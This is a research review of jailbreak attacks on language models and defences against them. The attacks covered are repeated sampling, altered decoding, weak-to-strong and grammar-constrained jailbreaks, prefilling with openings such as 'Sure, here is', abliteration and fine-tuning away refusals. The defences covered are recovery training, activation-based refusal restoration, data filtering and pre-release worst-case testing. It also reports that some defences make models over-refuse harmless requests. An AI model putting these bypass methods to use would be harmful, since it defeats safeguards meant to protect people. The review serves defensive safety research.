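A developer who samples one answer per request at the default setting gets a fair estimate of what happens when an ordinary user asks once. That estimate is a poor guide to what happens when someone asks 100 times, so the developer also needs the success rate for a stated number of tries. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) found that most of the increase from repeated sampling came within about three samples. But the study used very small models and simple automatic judges, and a model that complies once in 100 tries would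 usually pass a three-sample test.

BOA's results are a reason to test wider settings as well as the default, which can make a request look safe by excluding the harmful answers. Greedy decoding is a particularly weak test. It produced harmful answers to 13% of the prompts that Lin and colleagues took from an existing attack on Qwen3 8B, while BOA found harmful answers to 47%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that the best single version of a prompt attack fails on requests where other versions succeed.

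When a provider fixes the sampling settings, as Anthropic does on its newer models, customers can't choose the ones that sample most widely, but they can still resend the same request.

### Changing the probabilities themselves

Sampling settings cannot move a less probable token above a more probable one, but some attacks do so by altering the probabilities before the software draws a token.

In enforced decoding, the attacker raises a chosen token's score high enough that the model is certain to produce it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) used this in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* to make four open models begin with "Sure, here is". The models generated the rest themselves, except that the software replaced common refusal words with their opposites wherever they were about to appear. Another language model classified 69% to 91% of the answers as harmful, depending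 on which model was attacked. Forcing the opening has the same effect as prefilling it, but enforced decoding also lets the attacker intervene later, when the model starts to refuse.

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking uses two small models, one with its safety training intact and one without. At each step, the attacker shifts the large model's probabilities according to how the two small models differ. The small models differ most at the start of an answer, so their influence fades and the large model supplies most of the content. Zhao and colleagues reported success rates above 99% on two sets of requests, with answers more harmful than those the unsafe small model gave alone. With a 70-billion-parameter target and two 7-billion-parameter helpers, the attack needed about 20% more computation.

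Both methods require more access than changing the sampling settings does. A service can let customers choose a temperature without showing them any probabilities. To alter the probabilities, the attacker needs the model's scores for candidate tokens at every step and a way to change them before sampling. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking also requires an unsafe small model, ideally with the same vocabulary as the target. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could work through an API that reveals some of the scores, but they did not test this.

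Someone who has downloaded the weights has all of this access, but can also prefill the answer, which is simpler. Zhao and colleagues argue that their method is worth the extra effort because forcing the word "Sure" succeeded only 33% of the time on Llama 2. That figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests on a fine-tuned version of the model, where "Sure" was the least successful opening they tested and "Sure, here is" succeeded 69% of the time. Struppek and colleagues found that prefilling often succeeded on later models too, which further weakens the argument.

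More recent work uses grammar-constrained decoding, which allows only tokens that fit a formal grammar, such as that of a programming language. Programmers use it to get valid code, but it can also prevent the model from writing a refusal in ordinary sentences. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) attributes the weakness to safety training in which the preferred response to a harmful request is usually a refusal in natural language. Such training gives a model little practice in responding safely when it can only write code.

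## Which safeguards survive when the user runs the model?

Since anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out its filters, much depends on how far training can harden the weights themselves.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues argued that prefilling works because safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Their remedy is to train the model to break off a harmful answer and refuse. Each training example contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal that the model learns to produce next. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100.

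To keep the model useful, the researchers mixed in harmless requests x′, paired with the answers y′ that the model gave before the extra training. Training minimises

0.2 × mean[ −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + 0.8 × mean[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

The term containing r falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse after a harmful opening, and the term containing y′ stays low if the model keeps giving its original answers to harmless requests.

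They retrained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model using 256 harmful examples, then attacked it with requests from the HEx-PHI, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct test sets. Huang and colleagues had used MaliciousInstruct for their sampling attack.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 51.5% | 2.9% |
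| Prefilling, 20 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The sampling attack is scored on the most harmful of 49 answers to each request, so the retrained model resisted repeated attempts as well as single ones. The training helped less against GCG, a prompt optimisation method, whose success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model scored about two points lower on a test of general answer quality.

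Recovery training protects less well against longer openings. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, five times the longest opening in Qi and colleagues' training. The recovery-trained model refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the original model refused almost none.

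Recovery training can also reduce a model's usefulness more than it did on Llama 2. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) compared it with their own method on five models. On Llama 3 8B, recovery training cut compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous from 98% to 26%, and lowered the score on a conversation test from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. Qwen2.5 14B still answered the harmless requests, but its conversation score fell from 7.0 to 4.8.

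Coalson and Hong address a different weakness, which abliteration exploits: in many models, removing one direction from the internal activations is enough to stop refusals. Their method finds that direction, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the direction the model now relies on and repeats the process, ten times in all, so that several independent directions support refusal. The training does not include any harmful response openings.

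It still reduced the average attack success rate across the five models from 49.6% to 21.7% when attackers prefilled 5 to 25 tokens. Results varied widely by model. The rate was at or below 5.5% for both Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B, but stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama 3 8B. Against attacks that change the prompt, Llama 3 8B had the lowest average success rate of the five, at 0.5%, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have picked it as the safest. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training aimed at prefilling.

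### Restoring refusal during generation

An operator can also intervene while the model is writing. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a model partway through a harmful answer often refuses if the software reinserts the markers that open the model's turn. Their simpler defence inserts these markers at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a side branch. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the original answer.

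Their stronger version uses a small classifier that reads the model's activations at the inserted markers and stops the answer if they indicate harm, without waiting for the model to write anything. It caught nearly all harmful continuations after openings of up to 2,500 tokens, on models from several families. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, whereas a separate filter model took nearly half a second on a 10,000-token answer.

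Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked a model's internal signals for refusal and harm as it read a supplied opening. The refusal signal faded to the level seen with harmless requests. The harm signal weakened but remained detectable, which fits Kwon's finding that models comply with requests they internally represent as harmful. J-Anchor measures both signals just before the opening begins. If they indicate a risky request, J-Anchor restores the refusal signal whenever it drops, while the model reads the opening and while it writes.

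On Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B, short openings succeeded on 54% to 89% of requests without the defence and on at most 3.8% with it. The defence reduced the success rate of 500-token openings from between 83% and 94% to at most 2.5%. It worked less well on a fourth model, Qwen3 8B, where 11.5% of long openings still succeeded on one test set. On Gemma, pushing the activations in random directions worked almost as well as the defence (0.3% of openings succeeded), so the experiment gives little support to the idea that restoring refusal in particular is what matters for that model.

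The two papers report different results on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues reported that their classifier, used with Gemma 2, wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the XSTest benchmark. When Yang and colleagues used the classifier with Gemma 4, refusals on the same test rose from 12.0% to 60.4%, but they barely changed on Llama 3.1. J-Anchor raised Gemma 4's refusals only to 16.0%. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Operators should in any case check false alarms on the exact model they host.

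Both defences would suit a company that hosts an open-weight model and wants to keep offering prefilling. But they are part of the software around the model and leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs them in ordinary software gets the undefended model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare removing their checks to switching off a filter.

### Can refusal limit what people do with released weights?

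There is a simple argument that no safeguard can survive when the user runs the model. Users can remove outside filters, bypass trained refusals, and change the weights if the developer has hardened the model against prefilling and sampling attacks.

Users who run a model themselves can remove its filters because they control the software. Whether they can also bypass its trained refusals has to be tested. Struppek and colleagues found that they could on all 50 models tested, but the results for recovery training suggest that future models could resist much better. However, the researchers who tested recovery training did not tailor their prefilled openings to the hardened models, and it took tailored openings to get past the most resistant model in Struppek and colleagues' study.

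The claim about changing the weights is best supported for fine-tuning. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 55% of requests, compared with 89% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. Recovery training was more effective against harmless fine-tuning in their tests, which used plain requests. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the recovery-trained Gemma 2 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, its refusal rate on requests with a 100-token harmful opening fell from 90% to about 10%. An ordinary user who adapts a recovery-trained model may therefore remove its resistance to prefilling without noticing.

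Training can make refusals more resistant to abliteration. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests produce overlapping activations along the direction that abliteration removes. The attacker's estimate of that direction then carries little information, and deleting it leaves most refusals in place. The training also includes refusals that follow prefilled openings, as in Qi and colleagues' method.

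On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP lowered the average harm score after standard abliteration from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against Heretic, a tool that automatically searches for an effective edit, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.17. The prefilling result is less informative because the undefended model scored only 0.10 against the generic openings in the test. Across eight models, INSEP had the best average balance of safety and usefulness among seven defences. Some other defences had lower harm scores on individual models, but only because they had damaged the model. One such model refused 86% of harmless requests.

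Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against fine-tuning or against an attacker who searches for a new direction on the defended model. They say it makes attacks harder, but do not claim that it prevents them.

Struppek and colleagues found that abliterating a model can produce harmful answers more often than prefilling it with a standard opening. With five runs per request and no prefill, abliterated versions gave harmful answers to 98.3% of requests on GPT-OSS-120B, 91.6% on Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% on Qwen3-Next Thinking. The best standard opening reached only about 32% on Qwen3-Next Thinking in five tries.

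GPT-5.2 then compared the best answers from each method for clarity, completeness and depth. It chose the prefilled answers in 86.9% of cases on GPT-OSS, but chose those from the abliterated model in 85.8% of cases on Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% on Qwen3-Next Thinking. Tailored openings raised the share of prefilled answers chosen on Qwen3-Next Thinking to 28.5%. Blocking only prefilling would therefore remove the better method on GPT-OSS but the worse one on Qwen3-Next. The comparison is preliminary and doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

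The argument shows that refusal won't stop someone with the skill and money to retrain a model, but not that refusal is useless or that developers have nothing else to rely on.

### Does raising the cost help?

Most people who might misuse a model will not fine-tune it. If prefilling takes a few lines of code and fine-tuning takes data, hardware and some expertise, a model that resists prefilling should deter many of them.

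Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Casual users can then download the altered copy without knowing how it was made. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Hardening therefore delays the release of a good altered copy, and perhaps makes that copy worse, since removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities. INSEP could lengthen the delay if it forces people to fine-tune the model instead of using an automatic tool, but nobody has shown by how much.

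### Removing the knowledge

Prefilling cannot make a model reveal information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two blocklisted terms. The strictest version removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier in the final phase to restore the harmless ones. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

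The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted an attacker's fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which were added after the main training, had consistently failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

Models could still use information that filtering had removed when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

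The approach is better suited to dangers that depend on specialist knowledge found in a small part of the training data. A model doesn't need such knowledge to write a threatening letter, and many requests in the usual jailbreak tests are closer to that.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with GPT-OSS. It filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a body of text leaves a capable model plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter flagged,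 from much smaller models. Neither experiment tested the more important question of whether thorough filtering would work as well on a large model.

### Testing the worst copy before release

A developer can also assume that refusals will fail and ask what the model could do without them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked before release whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to a "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI defines High as capability that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes.

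Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with OpenAI's training methods and a computing budget of up to millions of dollars. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without lowering its score on a hard science test. They then trained it further on hacking challenges and on biology problems it could use a web browser to solve.

On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a fine-tuned copy beat the human experts. A developer who relied on the released model's score would have badly underestimated the danger. The copy still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

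Overall the fine-tuned copy did worse than o3, an API-only model that OpenAI had rated below High. It scored slightly higher than other open models on some biology tests and matched them on others. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those other models, so they probably underestimated the capabilities already available from open models. OpenAI's safety advisers agreed that the copy did not reach High, and the company released the original model's weights.

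This kind of test gives better evidence about released weights than any refusal rate does, because it doesn't depend on the safeguard that attackers will remove. But the company that wanted to release the model also ran the test and set the threshold. The result covers the training methods and tools of August 2025, and the weights will still be available when newer ones appear. Comparing each release with the models already out can also justify a long series of small steps that each look insignificant.

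### What a provider can do that a developer of open weights cannot

A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests and answers, keep logs, limit how many requests a customer sends and ban accounts. It can also send some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic's safeguards did when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. If a feature causes trouble, the provider can drop it from new models and retire the old ones, as Anthropic has been doing with models that accept prefills. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

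Prefilling has also been used to jailbreak models served through APIs. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, attacked six models through services that accepted prefills. A fixed opening succeeded on 57% of AdvBench requests to DeepSeek V3 and 49% of those to Gemini 2.0 Flash. When another language model rewrote the opening after each failure, the rates rose to 99.6% and 88%. These higher rates may be somewhat inflated, because the rewriting continued until a judge model declared success, and each retry added another chance of a false positive.

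Claude was more resistant. The rewritten openings succeeded on 12% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's answers often stopped after a few words, which suggests that a filter outside the model was cutting them off. But combining the rewritten openings with a method that disguises the request raised the success rates to 86% and 77%, compared with 64% and 38% for the disguise alone.

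Providers can also enable new attacks by giving users more control over a model. To get long harmful texts for their experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's own service until it complied with every harmful request in four test sets. OpenAI could have detected this and closed the account, though perhaps too late to prevent misuse. Developers can do neither once a user has downloaded the model.

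Keeping a capability behind an API may also only delay its spread. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. A year's delay can be useful if people spend it preparing, such as by fixing the software flaws that a new model can find.

A fair comparison has to weigh the risks of releasing weights against the benefits. Few organisations can afford to train a large model, and open weights let everyone else study, adapt and run one without depending on a single company's decisions. Research on prefilling has benefited from this access. Kwon needed the weights to block a model's attention to the opening of its response, and Qi and colleagues needed them to compare a chat model with its base version. Zhang and colleagues' classifier reads activations that many hosted services don't expose. If every developer had kept its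 weights private, outsiders could have done little of this work, including the work on defences that providers can now use.
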